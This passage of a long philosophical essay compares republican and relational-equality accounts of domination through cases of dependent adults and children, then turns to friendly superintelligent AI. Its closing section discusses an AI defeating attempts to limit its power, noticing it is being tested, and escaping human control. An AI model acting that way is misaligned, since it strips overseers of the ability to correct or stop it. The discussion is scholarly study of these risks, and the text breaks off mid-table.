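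If Kolodny is right about gratitude, kindness can help keep a person subordinate, because it gives her a reason to feel indebted for something that was already hers. A daughter may thank a kind father every day for letting her spend her own money, while a cruel father gives her nothing to be grateful for. Price had made a related point about benefactors.

Kolodny doesn't object to every inequality of power. A driving instructor can give a pupil orders, but only about driving and only for an hour, and the pupil can find another instructor. The pupil may also be the instructor's dentist. According to the review of *The Pecking Order* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kolodny calls such facts *tempering factors*. They include whether the unequal power is occasional, limited or escapable, and whether the two people are also equals in some other recognised relationship. Rules that treat the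 parties as equals can also temper the inequality.

Hardly any of this tempers the power of Anna's father. He has it every day and over most of what she does, no rules govern how he uses it, and she has nowhere else to go. They are equals as voters, which helps a little. Kolodny and Pettit would therefore both object to his power over her, and they would recommend similar changes. A separate account would limit the father's power, another home would let Anna escape it, and a tribunal would subject it to rules. Kolodny would favor these changes because they stop Anna from being her father's inferior, and Pettit would favor them because they make her free.

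Kolodny's explanation works better in the case of the giant, who lives far from the villagers and doesn't lord it over anyone. Kolodny can say that the villagers have no complaint, and the general with his missiles isn't anyone's superior either. Kolodny's theory also explains why a daughter might mind having to ask her father for money even if she was certain of getting it, since both are adults and only she has to ask.

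### Pettit's answer

Kolodny also attacks the republicans directly in his book. He says that they object to the mere possibility of bad treatment, in "some counterfactual world", while he objects to what happens in this one. He says they also object to being subject to any will at all, including the wills of groups. He argues that these two objections together make domination inescapable. If everyone else decided to encroach on you, they would succeed, so on the republican view everyone else dominates you.

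Pettit replies that Kolodny has confused what an agent can do now with the possibility that such an agent will appear one day. Only the first is domination, and it is a fact about the actual world. Anna's father really does control her money, just as a parked car really can do ninety miles an hour. Kolodny himself says that power over someone depends partly on what one can do to her, so he cannot consistently find such facts mysterious.

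Pettit's requirement that dominators know of their power also applies to groups. On his view, if all the customers in a café would willingly help throw you out, but each believes he is the only one, they don't dominate you. Kolodny answers that ignorance hardly counts as the kind of outside restraint republicans ask for, and that the customers are likely to find out about each other. Pettit grants that they may, but says this makes domination likely but not yet actual.

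His distinction between the two senses of "possible" seems sound, and it answers the charge that republicans fear things that don't exist. The requirement of knowledge raises a difficulty. If a letter giving Anna's father the right to withhold her money lay unopened in the hall, he would not yet dominate her under this requirement, but it would be unwise for her to rely on his leaving it unopened. In this case, at least, she has to consider probabilities, as the liberals say.

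In *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, Icardi (2025) suggests that republicans could also escape some of Kolodny's objections by adopting Dorothea Gädeke's structural account of domination. If domination must rest on social structures, random strangers who might gang up on someone don't dominate her. Anna's father could still dominate her, because the benefits system gives him her money and no institution makes him answer for it.

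Pettit also attacks Kolodny's theory. On that theory, a person's inferiority depends partly on attitudes, so Pettit argues that either party can end it without any change in the law. Ibsen's Torvald could end it by being full of goodwill and perhaps regretting his legal power over Nora. Nora could also end it by being defiant, which implies that she is partly to blame if she isn't. Pettit thinks this gives the law too small a role.

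The complaint about blame has some force, because it is hard to ask a dependent woman to defy the man who feeds her. But Pettit seems to be wrong about Torvald. On the list he quotes, any one of the three conditions is enough to make Nora inferior. Even if Torvald regrets his power, Nora remains inferior if she is grateful to him for not using it, because she has then submitted. Kolodny did once write, as Lovett and Pettit note, that it was enough for the powerful to be "resolutely disposed to refrain" from using their power, but on his later account their goodwill alone is not enough.

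### When the protector is an organisation

The two theories differ most when no individual is in charge. Kolodny holds that only natural persons can be anyone's superior, and that ranking a person below a collective body would be "a kind of category mistake." Pettit holds that a collective body can dominate people as long as it can act. On his view, a town council dominates the residents of one district if it can discriminate against them at will, and a team of lifeguards would dominate people if it had unlimited power to decide who may swim.

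Pettit uses these two examples to distinguish groups that can form new plans to suit new circumstances, like the council, from groups that only carry out plans they already have, like the lifeguards. He thinks the people of a democracy resemble the lifeguards. They have ready-made ways of voting governments out and taking them to court, but none of persecuting one citizen. Kolodny objects that they wouldn't need one, because they could stop restraining the state and let it persecute the citizen. Pettit answers that a plan for checking the state doesn't include a plan for ceasing to check it. This answer is persuasive if millions of people would have to stop together, but less so for Anna's tribunal, which can abandon her by leaving her letter in a tray.

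Suppose Anna's father dies and a charity takes over her money. Its clerks follow a rulebook and decide nothing for themselves. Nine trustees, who serve one-year terms and vote in secret, can change the rulebook whenever they like, and nobody outside the charity can overrule them. If they vote to stop paying for visits to friends, Anna will stay at home.

Pettit can say that the charity dominates Anna, much as her father did. Kolodny can't call the charity her superior, but what he says about the state bears on the people who run the charity. He remarks that the state is "other people", and that citizens may complain of being inferior to those who make its decisions. One condition that would help answer this complaint is "Least Discretion", which requires officials to use no more discretion than the purpose of their office needs. Others require them to act for impersonal reasons and to answer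 to the people they govern. If these conditions bind Anna's trustees from outside, they amount to something close to republican checks. Pettit finds it unclear whether Kolodny means that, or means only that good officials will observe them. If he means only the latter, Anna would again depend on kindness, now that of the nine trustees.

The trustees may well observe them. Each has only a ninth of the vote and will be gone in a year, so none of them is above Anna as her father was. Kolodny can explain why she might find this a relief, and why some people would rather deal with an office than a relative. But she still can't see her friend unless the charity lets her. Kolodny allows that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in itself, though he thinks inferiority is the more obvious complaint. Under the charity, Anna's more obvious complaint is her subjection, and Pettit's theory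 describes that better. His theory also applies more readily to a firm or a superintelligent AI, neither of which is a natural person.

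## Dependents who cannot contest or leave, 2008 to 2024

Anna can say which friend she wants to see, and she could take a refusal to a tribunal if there were one. A baby or a man in the last stages of dementia can't do either. They also can't move out on their own, and letting them try would be dangerous. Republicans usually propose contestability and exit as remedies for unchecked power, so they need to explain what would protect people who can use neither. Feminist philosophers have pressed them on this, beginning by attacking their definition of domination.

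### Whether every carer dominates

In 2008 the philosopher Marilyn Friedman argued that Pettit's definition of domination covers far too many people, because it depends on a capacity to interfere, and people often use the same capacity to help one another. The philosopher Anca Gheaus, in *Republican Families?*, quotes her as saying that a good carer must be able to handle situations nobody could have predicted. A woman who looks after her confused mother has to be able to lock the front door, hide the car keys and call off an outing. If merely having these abilities amounts to domination, she can stop dominating her mother only by abandoning her. Friedman preferred to ask whether carers actually interfere arbitrarily. She also thought Pettit looked down on dependence, because he describes dominated people as dependent and indebted, and free people as those who count for something.

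Republicans can answer that Friedman overlooks the word "arbitrarily". The daughter may keep her ability to lock the door, but she should lose the ability to lock it for any reason she likes without answering to anyone, which she has only because nobody protects her mother. Marie Garrau, a philosopher writing in French, made this reply in 2009. M. Victoria Costa, who has defended Pettit against several feminist objections, also follows his definition.

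This is a good defence of the definition, but Friedman still has a practical point, because the two capacities are hard to separate in a private house. At three in the morning the daughter has to decide whether her mother's chest pain needs an ambulance, and she answers to nobody until the next day at the earliest. A review could make her answer for the decision later, but only if somebody else learns that she made it.

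### Garrau's attempt to join the two theories

Garrau thought that care ethicists needed republicanism. They often call for a "caring society", but she complained that they seldom say which institutions would produce one, which leads critics to suspect them of wanting the state to treat citizens like patients. Care ethicists had usually replied that a good carer respects the other person's autonomy and listens to what he wants. Garrau asked what would guarantee that the carer listened. If only the carer's conscience does, the dependent is still subject to unchecked power, like someone with a kind master.

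Garrau also showed that carers have reason to fear domination. The person they look after can play on their sense of duty by inventing new needs. An unpaid carer often relies on a husband's income, as Kittay had pointed out, and paid carers earn little and have low standing. They can't easily strike, because the people they look after would go unfed. These pressures also harm dependents, since an exhausted carer finds it harder to be patient and attentive. Garrau concluded that protecting carers may be one of the best ways to protect the people they look after.

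Garrau borrowed from Pettit a distinction between sanctions, which punish a carer after she has done wrong, and filters, which limit beforehand what she is likely to do. A nursing home uses filters when it trains its staff, hires enough of them and sets rules about restraint. Garrau preferred filters because a carer who fears punishment may put off an urgent decision or become guarded with her patient. She also wanted a third person in the relationship to share the work and see what goes on. This might be a paid helper when a relative does most of the caring, or a relative when a paid helper does.

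Garrau distinguished between a slave, who can object but whom nobody with power has to listen to, and a man with advanced dementia, who may be unable to object even though everybody around him would listen. Garrau thought the man's silence called for extra vigilance from his carers, backed by a stronger legal status and by institutions set up for people like him.

The distinction explains why the slave's silence is an injustice, while the patient's is a misfortune. It doesn't make the patient safer, because the patient can never object, so a carer who would respect an objection is under no more control than one who would ignore it. The stronger legal status matters more, since it can require someone other than the carer to check on the patient.

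Garrau concluded that a caring society would have to be republican, but that republicanism alone would not produce one. Republicanism treats care as a political matter only because domination may occur in it, and does little to explain why people should want more care.

### The woman who wanted a hand to hold

Simon Laumann Jørgensen's *Care and its constraints* (2018) begins with a case he learned of secondhand. A lonely woman who was afraid of dying rang her municipal care office and asked for someone to come and hold her hand. The office refused because hand-holding was not on its list of services, and she died that night.

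Jørgensen thinks that Pettit's theory would not have sent anyone either, because Pettit chose to consider only able-minded adults. Pettit asks the state to secure the choices that such adults can make by themselves with some basic help from common resources, and that everyone could make at the same time. The theory therefore supports medical treatment, a wheelchair and an income, but not company, because nobody can be sure that another person will agree to provide it. Pettit thinks people can expect such care from friends and lovers, though even then it remains partly a gift.

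Jørgensen argues that these limits look arbitrary once a theory covers whole lives. People don't all need intensive care at once, because they are babies, invalids and old people at different times. A state cannot order someone to be a dying woman's friend, but it can hire and train willing people to sit with any dying person who asks. Jørgensen also thinks the eyeball test falls short because it ensures that people can look others in the eye without fear but doesn't require anyone to look back.

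He is right that the theory leaves something out, but his example doesn't quite fit his explanation. The woman was an adult who knew what she wanted and telephoned to ask for it, so Pettit's restriction to able-minded adults would not have excluded her. The theory has trouble with her case because nobody interfered with her. The office neglected her, which makes hers a case for Goodin's vulnerability principle. A right of appeal would not have helped, because she would have died before anyone heard her appeal.

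Republicans could still favour a hand-holding service. If only one neighbour would sit with the woman, she would have to keep that neighbour happy, and a public service would make this less necessary. But on this argument, the visit matters as protection against the neighbour, and the woman wanted company. Jørgensen suspects that a theory with these priorities would imply that care robots are preferable to human carers, because robots are less likely to dominate. Robots would be less likely to dominate her only if nobody could use them to control her.

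### What money can fix

Republicans have a stronger answer on economic dependence. In 2000 Anne Phillips doubted that they could object to women doing the caring while men earn the money, as long as the women have chosen this. Costa replied in 2013, in a passage that Gheaus quotes, that economic dependency is bad because it creates "vulnerability to interference", whether a woman depends on her partner or on a welfare programme. So a carer who leaves her husband and lives on benefits has gained little if an official can stop the payments at will. Costa thought policy could deal with this kind of domination, and her argument supports policies such as an income that comes by right and that nobody can withhold on a whim.

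Gheaus agrees that policy can do much but doubts it can do everything. In her example, Ada brings up the children while Bob earns the money. If they separate, she will depend on him for an income and he will depend on her for his relationship with the children. A court can order Bob to share his pay and Ada to let him visit. But Bob may still take a more enjoyable job that pays less, and Ada may still influence what the children think of him, since no law can guarantee a child's trust. Gheaus contrasts this with depending on the only bread-seller, whose power over you ends when a law makes him serve you.

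Unlike their children, who had no choice, Ada and Bob could have avoided much of this by sharing the work differently. Gheaus thinks that adults with real alternatives may have to take some responsibility for such choices.

### Judging power over children by their interests

Costa also argued that children can be dominated even though they aren't yet autonomous. Non-domination is only the absence of a certain kind of relationship, so someone can have it without having developed the capacity for autonomy.

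Gheaus (2020) argues in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* that the usual tests of domination don't work for children. The control test fails because a four-year-old should not control whether she goes to the dentist, and the procedural test fails because a toddler can't know the rules that limit her parents' power. Under either test, anyone who looks after a small child dominates her, however carefully the law regulates their care, so neither test distinguishes better arrangements from worse ones.

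Gheaus therefore returns to the interest-tracking reading and revises it. Pettit had meant the interests that people are disposed to avow, but a child may avow an interest in a fifth ice cream and none in going to school. Gheaus assesses power over children by what is good for them in matters they can't yet judge, and by their own views in matters they can. A ten-year-old might decide whom to play with but not whether to have a vaccination. A child's interests include food, safety and affection, as well as becoming autonomous and making the choices she is already old enough to make.

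On this test, parents dominate a child to the extent that they could set back her interests with impunity, even if she is better off with them than with nobody. As Gheaus points out, even very bad parents are better for children than having no parents, yet critics were right to condemn the Roman father's power of life and death over his children.

By this standard, ordinary parents have too much power even in countries with good child-protection laws. Many legal systems let them refuse a vaccination that would benefit the child, or circumcise a son to preserve their own culture. They can also dismiss a nanny who has cared for a child for years and forbid her to visit. Gheaus thinks republicans should object to parents having such powers, whereas liberals object when parents use them badly.

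One drawback of her test is that somebody has to decide what is good for the child. People disagree about religion, discipline and diet, and whoever settles these questions gains power over both the child and her parents. Pettit could leave such questions to the adults concerned, but someone else has to decide them for a baby.

Thom Brooks (2024), in *Republican Children*, argues that parents need not dominate their children. He holds that parental authority is legitimate if citizens set its limits through public deliberation and parents stay within them. A parent may raise a child as a vegetarian but may not starve her, just as a police officer may decide whether to arrest a suspect, but only on permitted grounds. Children have no say in these limits, but Brooks replies that no citizen takes part in every decision and that children will get their turn when they grow up.

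Brooks is right that discretion within limits need not be arbitrary. But a three-year-old, unlike the suspect who can challenge his arrest in court, has no way to challenge how that discretion is used. The limits might also be too wide. If citizens decided after long debate that fathers could beat their children, those children would still live at their fathers' mercy. Brooks could reply that the limits have to serve the child's best interests, but he would then be using something close to Gheaus's test. His point about growing up also doesn't apply to a person with a lifelong disability.

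### Why some of the power has to stay

Gheaus finds that parents have too much power and asks whether the law could remove all of the excess. She thinks it could not, and that trying to do so would harm children.

Parents make many small decisions every day, often with no time to think, and some of these decisions properly serve the parents' own interests. A father who loves football may take the family to a match on Saturday when his daughter would have got more out of a museum. Adults who live together can agree to take turns, but a small child can't, so her parents have to decide whose turn it is. To make sure these decisions never disadvantaged her too much, somebody would have to monitor the family constantly, and the parents would have to monitor themselves. Gheaus thinks this monitoring would destroy intimacy, and that children need intimacy more than they need complete non-domination.

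So children are better off with parents who have some dominating power over them, although they gain nothing when the parents use it. Gheaus says that this power is regrettable but worth accepting, and she doesn't claim that the child's benefit from the relationship stops it from being domination. Kittay would see nothing to regret in this power, because she calls power domination only when someone uses it illegitimately.

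In *Republican Families?*, Gheaus adds that intimacy may involve this kind of power by definition, because people who are close can hurt each other. This argument is weaker than the one about monitoring, because a mother who turns cold can make her child miserable without interfering, in Pettit's sense, with any of the child's choices. But the monitoring argument depends partly on facts about families. Constant surveillance would probably ruin most of them, but two visits a year from a nurse or a teacher asking about a bruise probably would not. So the need for intimacy shows that parents must keep some unchecked power, but not that they must keep as much as they have now.

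Parents can't solve the problem individually. In *Having slaves and raising children*, published on Justice Everywhere, Gheaus says that a benevolent slave-owner who reads Pettit can free his slaves, whereas a parent who gave up custody to the state would hardly benefit the child. John Ferejohn, another republican, suggested relying on parents' virtue. Gheaus replies that republicans don't accept virtue as a safeguard anywhere else, and that the figures on abuse and neglect give little reason to accept it here.

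### Dividing the care of children

Gheaus uses Goodin's four conditions for an exploitable dependency to find a remedy. In *Children's Vulnerability and Legitimate Authority Over Children*, Gheaus argues that three of them are unavoidable: children will always need care, adults will always have more power than they do, and carers must keep some discretion. The remaining condition, the child's dependence on a single source of care, can be removed. Two parents who live together count as a single source because their interests are so closely joined that each may cover up the other's failings.

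She calls this a monopoly of care. Most parents are glad to have grandparents, teachers and neighbours involved, but these people see the child only while the parents allow it. Pettit mentions being the only doctor or police officer around as a source of dominating power.

At the least, Gheaus would end parents' right to shut out other adults when this doesn't serve the child. A schoolgirl could choose to spend Sunday morning at a museum with her teacher instead of playing sport with her parents. A teenager who got on terribly with her parents could stay with another adult who cared about her. The adults would need approval, but they would only have to show that they were unlikely to harm children. Gheaus thinks this would be much easier than licensing parents, because experts keep changing their minds about what good parenting is, and because taking children from parents who failed the test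 could destroy relationships the children value.

A right to keep up a relationship is no use to a child who has no relationships outside her family. So Gheaus proposes that all children over the age of one attend good day care, followed by kindergartens and schools that offer care as well as lessons. Day care would be compulsory, because parents who could withdraw a child at will would still have a monopoly. She also suggests that the state give every child a godparent, in a non-religious sense. The godparent would live elsewhere and not have custody, but would have duties towards the child and a right to remain in her life.

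This would give children what Gheaus calls temporary exit. A girl could turn to her godparent when things went wrong at home, without leaving her parents for good. A one-year-old can't decide to turn to anyone, so the day-care worker is useful to her mainly as a witness.

Gheaus cites research that good day care benefits children over the age of one, that children are safer on average in formal childcare than at home, and that having one dependable adult helps them become resilient. These findings are a good reason to offer day care to everybody, but they don't show that a child thriving at home gains from having to attend, or that a vast public system could keep enough well-trained staff for long enough to get the same results. Gheaus doesn't claim her scheme would be best for every child. She thinks children are owed adequate care, and that republicans should accept some loss in other respects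 to reduce domination.

Having more carers also brings a risk. Suppose one carer in five is bad, and a child's carers are good or bad independently of one another.

| Number of carers | Chance of at least one good carer | Chance of at least one bad carer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% |

With three carers instead of one, the child is almost certain to have a good carer, but she is also more than twice as likely to have a bad one. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the good carers can notice and correct what the bad one does. It may not be if each carer sees the child alone and they never speak to each other. Gheaus expects regular contact with several adults to deter abuse and make it easier to detect. Vetting the extra carers would also reduce the figures in the last column.

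To the objection that carers may quarrel, she replies that society already encourages divorced parents to share the upbringing of their children, and they probably quarrel more than most. She accepts that the scheme might put some people off having children, but says the ban on child labour might do the same, and that was no reason to allow child labour.

A republican should worry more about the state, which would run the day care and vet the godparents. Gheaus accepts that parents might lose the right to move house freely, because moving would cut the child off from her other carers. Véronique Munoz-Dardé, whom she quotes, thought that children are best protected when the family and the state each limit the other's power over them. That is a reason not to let one ministry provide all the alternatives to parental care, just as it is a reason not to let parents exclude everyone else. Independent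 nurseries, and godparents whom the child helps to choose as she gets older, would fit Gheaus's principle better.

### Adults who will not regain their independence

Gheaus says the same analysis applies to adults whose mental impairments justify paternalism and who can't leave all their carers. Tom, an invented example, is eighty-one and has advanced dementia. His wife Ruth washes and feeds him, manages his money and decides who may visit. She is devoted to him, and nobody checks what she does.

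Unlike a small child, Tom could once speak for himself. Gheaus thinks that people with power over someone who can't consent should follow the wishes he expressed when he could, or his objective interests if he never could. Tom always wanted his brother at his birthday parties, so Ruth ought to invite the brother even though she can't stand him. Kittay's daughter Sesha never had the chance to leave such instructions, so her carers have to go by what is good for her and what she plainly enjoys. Old wishes can also conflict with new pleasures. If Tom was a vegetarian all his life and now happily reaches for the sausages, it isn't obvious whether his wife should follow his past wishes or his present ones.

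Somebody else could contest decisions on Tom's behalf. According to Jørgensen, Pettit suggests that public bodies might represent the interests of vulnerable groups. Tom also needs somebody closer to him, who visits, can see the accounts and can take Ruth's decisions to a tribunal. This representative would have some power over him, and might ignore his distress or object to everything his wife does. The best protection is to keep each person's power small. Ruth could run Tom's life from day to day, but she couldn't dismiss the representative. The representative could bring a case, which only the tribunal could decide, and the tribunal could reverse a decision without taking over the running of Tom's life. The control reading would require Tom to control them, which he can't do, so the next best thing is that nobody has complete control over him.

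A representative may miss problems, so Tom also needs regular independent reviews, even if no one complains. A reviewer could see him without Ruth in the room, check whether he was losing weight, and ask whether she still needed all her powers. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, calls for regular, independent review of measures that affect a person's legal capacity. One or two reviews a year would be far less than the constant monitoring that Gheaus fears.

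The convention also requires states to give people the support they need to exercise their legal capacity. Many reformers conclude that *supported decision-making* should replace guardianship. A guardian makes decisions for someone, whereas a supporter explains the options and helps the person express a choice, which then has legal force.

This would suit Anna well. Her father could go through her official letters with her, but he could no longer refuse her the bus fare. He could still tell her, falsely, that she couldn't afford it. She would be safer with a second supporter whom she had chosen and could replace.

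Tom could not manage his savings, however much support he had. He can perhaps choose between two jumpers, or turn his head away from the spoon, and a good carer respects that. In larger matters, supporters who say they are interpreting his will may be deciding for him, possibly with fewer legal duties than a guardian. Counting the guardianships a reform had ended would not reveal this. Researchers would have to find out who actually made the decisions and whether anyone could challenge them.

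People in Tom's condition can't campaign for such protections. Costa argues that existing republics became more inclusive because citizens with civic virtue acted together to contest exclusion. Tom has to rely on others to do this for him, including carers like Ruth, who may not welcome the inspections.

Republicans can demand that nobody have unchecked power over Anna, but if they demanded the same for Tom, Ruth could not look after him at home. They can still ask, for each power Ruth has, whether Tom needs her to have it. He needs her to decide when to bathe him, whether he is well enough to go out and what to do when he wakes frightened at night. No inspector can supervise all of that without making his care worse. But however kind Ruth is, Tom doesn't need her to be the only person who sees his bank statements, or to be able to keep his brother away for good.

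## Friendly superintelligent AI, 2023 to 2026

Tom depends on Ruth because he can no longer run his own life. Some writers on AI have imagined everyone depending on a machine in a similar way. People would still know what they wanted and could say so, as Anna can, but the machine would be so much cleverer that no court could make it obey. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argued in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that these people would be unfree however well the machine treated them.

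Sparrow starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that once computers got control, people would survive "at their sufferance", and that with luck the computers might keep them as pets. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined a *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. One might arrive suddenly, because if people built an AI slightly cleverer than themselves, it could build one slightly cleverer than itself, and so on, perhaps too fast for anyone to step in.

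Many people who worry about superintelligent AI work on the Friendly AI problem, which is how to make sure that such a machine keeps caring about human interests. Sparrow asks what life would be like if a superintelligence arrived and this problem had been solved. He takes no view on whether a superintelligence is likely.

Current AI systems are not Friendly AI. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026), Ma quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, as saying that these systems mainly aim to achieve whatever goal people give them, not human well-being.

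### Why a pet with a kind owner is not free

Sparrow thinks people under a Friendly AI would live like a dog that may roam the whole house but plays only because its owner allows it. He considers three replies.

One objection is that a Friendly AI would interfere only when this was in people's interests. Sparrow answers that a dictator who did the same would still be a dictator. He thinks power used in your interests leaves you free only if you could resist it. He quotes Pettit's 1997 definition, but his demand that people be able to resist is closer to the later control reading. Anna could neither summon nor dismiss the inspector who supervised her father, so the inspector would fail Sparrow's test.

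Or the AI might consult people first. Sparrow takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell the idea of an AI that finds the best means to people's ends and leaves the ends to them. He agrees that AI can be useful in this way, but he holds that power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". This means that the powerful must justify what they do in terms that other people accept, and that something must stop them when they fail to convince people. For governments, Sparrow says, the ultimate check is the citizens' ability to overthrow them.

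An AI that consulted everybody would hear their reasons but would not be forced to act on them. Anna's father might similarly ask her every Monday what she wanted to do that week and go along with it, but she would have no recourse if he refused. Sparrow points out that people worry about friendliness because they expect a superintelligence to defeat any attempt to limit its power. A human dictator needs soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, any of whom may disobey. A superintelligence that ran its own machines would not need anyone's cooperation, so its power might be even more secure.

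The last reply is that the AI's makers might guarantee that it would never want to harm people. Sparrow admits that this pushes republican ideas to their limits. He thinks people are still subject to the AI's whims if it could harm them when it wanted to, even if it never wants to. He allows that they could remain free if the AI's design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm them. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he isn't sure that a machine with such a limit would count as an agent.

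### Whether an AI that cannot want to interfere has the power to

Sparrow distinguishes an AI that will never want to harm people from one that is unable to want to. The distinction matters a great deal to a republican, although a liberal critic would find it pointless because people are equally safe with either AI. Lovett and Pettit ask how well protected people are *whatever* the powerful agent wants, and that question is hard to apply to a machine that can want only one thing. Pettit's remark that inner restraint counts when it disables someone, as a deep neurosis might, suggests an answer, which is that a machine unable to form the wish to interfere lacks the power to interfere at will.

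An AI that could not choose to interfere would be dangerous in the way a dam is, but it seems it would not be anyone's master. A dam above a village could drown everybody in it, and the villagers have reason to worry about cracks and about whoever works the sluices. But they don't live at the dam's discretion, because the dam doesn't choose to hold back the water.

An AI that cannot want to harm people can still overrule them whenever it thinks they are harming themselves. Anna's father stopped paying for her visits to her friend because he thought the friend was bad for her, and he would have done the same if he had been psychologically incapable of wanting anything but her good. To remove this power from an AI, its makers would have to make it unable to want to override people's own decisions, which is a different design and a harder one to specify when those decisions conflict.

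Sparrow also warns that locking in an AI's motives makes it more likely that its idea of people's interests will differ from their own. He has in mind Bostrom's story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses human beings as raw material. Fixed motives would bind later generations too. Ulysses himself told his sailors to keep him tied to the mast, but people born a century after the AI was built would live under instructions that somebody else had given. Nobody could use the AI against them on a whim, yet on the control reading they would still be subject to a power they did not control.

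It would also be hard to tell an AI that could not want to interfere from one that merely didn't want to yet. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) proposes judging a superintelligence by how it treats weaker agents, much as one might judge people by how they treat animals. Like the screening of payees, this test might pick out a kinder machine, but it would not reduce the machine's power. A superintelligence might well realise it was being tested, too.

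### Sparrow's case for stopping

Sparrow concludes that if research carries a real risk of leading to superintelligence, people have strong reason to halt it. He suggests the world might treat work on AI as it treats work on chemical and biological weapons. He calls the effort to make AI friendly a distraction, and suspects that it attracts so much attention partly because the organisations paying for it already have great power over the people who use their products. He concedes that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but says they should see this as "threat rather than promise".

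His argument supports part of this, since it shows that friendliness would leave one serious objection to superintelligence standing. It doesn't show that the objection outweighs everything a superintelligence might do for people, such as curing diseases. Sidney had allowed that someone with a good master might be better off on the whole and still unfree. Nor does the argument show that work on friendliness is a distraction. If one country stops building superintelligence and another carries on, everybody may end up with a master anyway, and whether that master is kind will matter a great deal.

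Others want AI contained because they think it is dangerous. Constantin reported in *'We're creating alien beings'* (2026) that Hinton joined 400 scientists that October in calling for a global body to contain AI. Someone concerned only about the danger could drop this demand once engineers had shown that a superintelligence would be safe, but Sparrow would also need them to show that people could control it.

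### Luck's reply

Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, answered Sparrow in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024). He compares building a superintelligence to boarding a plane. Most people will risk a crash because the plane will probably get them where they want to go. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds. Similarly, if Sparrow is right that even a friendly superintelligence would be bad, people can decide against building one without working out how likely an unfriendly one is. So Luck thinks Sparrow's claim is worth checking.

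He does this by putting God in the AI's place. Anyone who rejects every form of domination would have to hope that there is no God, because God could interfere in people's choices and they could do nothing about it. Luck expects this to trouble anyone who would like God to exist, including nonbelievers. To avoid disputes between religions, he uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, which for Swinburne implies perfect goodness.

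Sparrow's answers also apply to God. God would interfere only out of goodness, but so would the benevolent dictator. God might consult people first, but they could not overthrow God if they disagreed. Philosophers don't usually deny that God is an agent just because God cannot want to do wrong. Luck adds that most people cannot want to torture a child for fun, and they are agents too. This is a good answer to Sparrow's doubt about whether a machine with built-in limits could be an agent.

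A republican could agree that a world with a God in it would be less free. Richard Price instead held that subjection to a being whose goodness cannot fail is freedom. Sparrow comes close to Price's view when he allows that people could be free under an AI that was unable to act against their interests. But a perfectly good God could act against human interests, for instance to protect somebody else, and so would not meet Sparrow's condition. Luck asks whether we should want an AI to meet it.

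Luck describes two futures in which a friendly superintelligence makes people so rich that luxury corrupts them, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their comforts. In one future the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better. He concludes that we should want to be *optimally* free rather than *maximally* free, which means having as much freedom as we can while something is still able to stop us when stopping us is right.

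Luck thinks only some wrongs justify interference. Someone should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly, because interference itself reduces freedom.

The example of the aliens is powerful, but it doesn't show that the AI should answer to nobody. Republicans have never claimed a freedom to attack other people. They think the police can stop a murderer without dominating him if the police answer to laws he helps control. Republicans also have reason to want a check on humanity, because the aliens would be at its mercy. People could authorise an AI in advance to block wars of aggression, as Ulysses authorised his sailors to keep him tied to the mast, while keeping control of everything else it did.

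Luck could reply that people as corrupt as these would cancel the authorisation before they attacked. This is the hardest part of his case for republicans to answer, because anyone with final authority can use it wickedly, and sometimes the public will. But Luck stipulates that the AI in his story is right, whereas real protectors only think they are. Anna's father believed he was stopping her visits for the right reasons, and under Luck's principle she has nobody to ask whether he was.

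### Parents and mothers

To make optimal freedom seem less strange, Luck points out that most people already accept domination in families. He cites Gheaus's argument that children are better off if their parents keep some dominating power over them. He uses this example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. Children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, so benevolent domination may be right for children but wrong for adults. He mentions that someone might argue that humans are too immature to govern themselves, but says he is not making that argument.

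Gheaus's view supports an all-powerful AI even less than Luck's caution suggests. She regrets the power that parents keep and wants to spread it among several adults. Most children also grow up and leave, whereas people under a superintelligence might have no other protector to turn to and no prospect of catching up with it.

Hinton uses the comparison with fewer reservations. Fortune (2025) reports his argument that a baby controlling its mother is our only model of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, so developers should give AI something like maternal instincts. In BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*, he applies the care-based view to all of humanity, saying people should think of "AIs as our mothers and us as the babies".

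A baby can get its mother out of bed at three in the morning only because she minds when it cries. It can't make her do anything she has decided against, such as calling off a vaccination. Hinton has also said, in a remark Boran (2026) quotes, that "an assistant is someone you can fire" but "you can't fire your mother". He was recommending mothers as a model for AI, but republicans would object to the model for the same reason. Boran asks for governance and accountability instead.

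Hinton's position is easier to defend if he is right that more powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does. If people cannot avoid having a protector they can't control, they have good reason to want one that loves them. Hinton has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and he describes maternal AI as the best he can do so far.

Luck himself doubts that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate people. *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”* (Koutsakis and Giannakaki, 2024), a short reply, calls his approach highly problematic if we understand how the AI works and even more problematic if we don't. The second case is more worrying, because people who couldn't follow the AI's reasons would have trouble telling right domination from wrong.

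### Rost's six conditions

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, builds a theory around that difficulty. He argues that theories of government have always rested on the unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. He sets out six necessary conditions for acceptable authority and applies them to existing institutions before turning to AI.

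Rost imagines a much more limited AI than Sparrow does. It has one defined job, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. Human institutions decide everything else, have a legal right to suspend or dissolve it, and must renew its mandate from time to time. Rost also assumes that the AI is trying to do its job. Even so, he finds that four of the six conditions fail because of the gap in ability itself.

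| Condition | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
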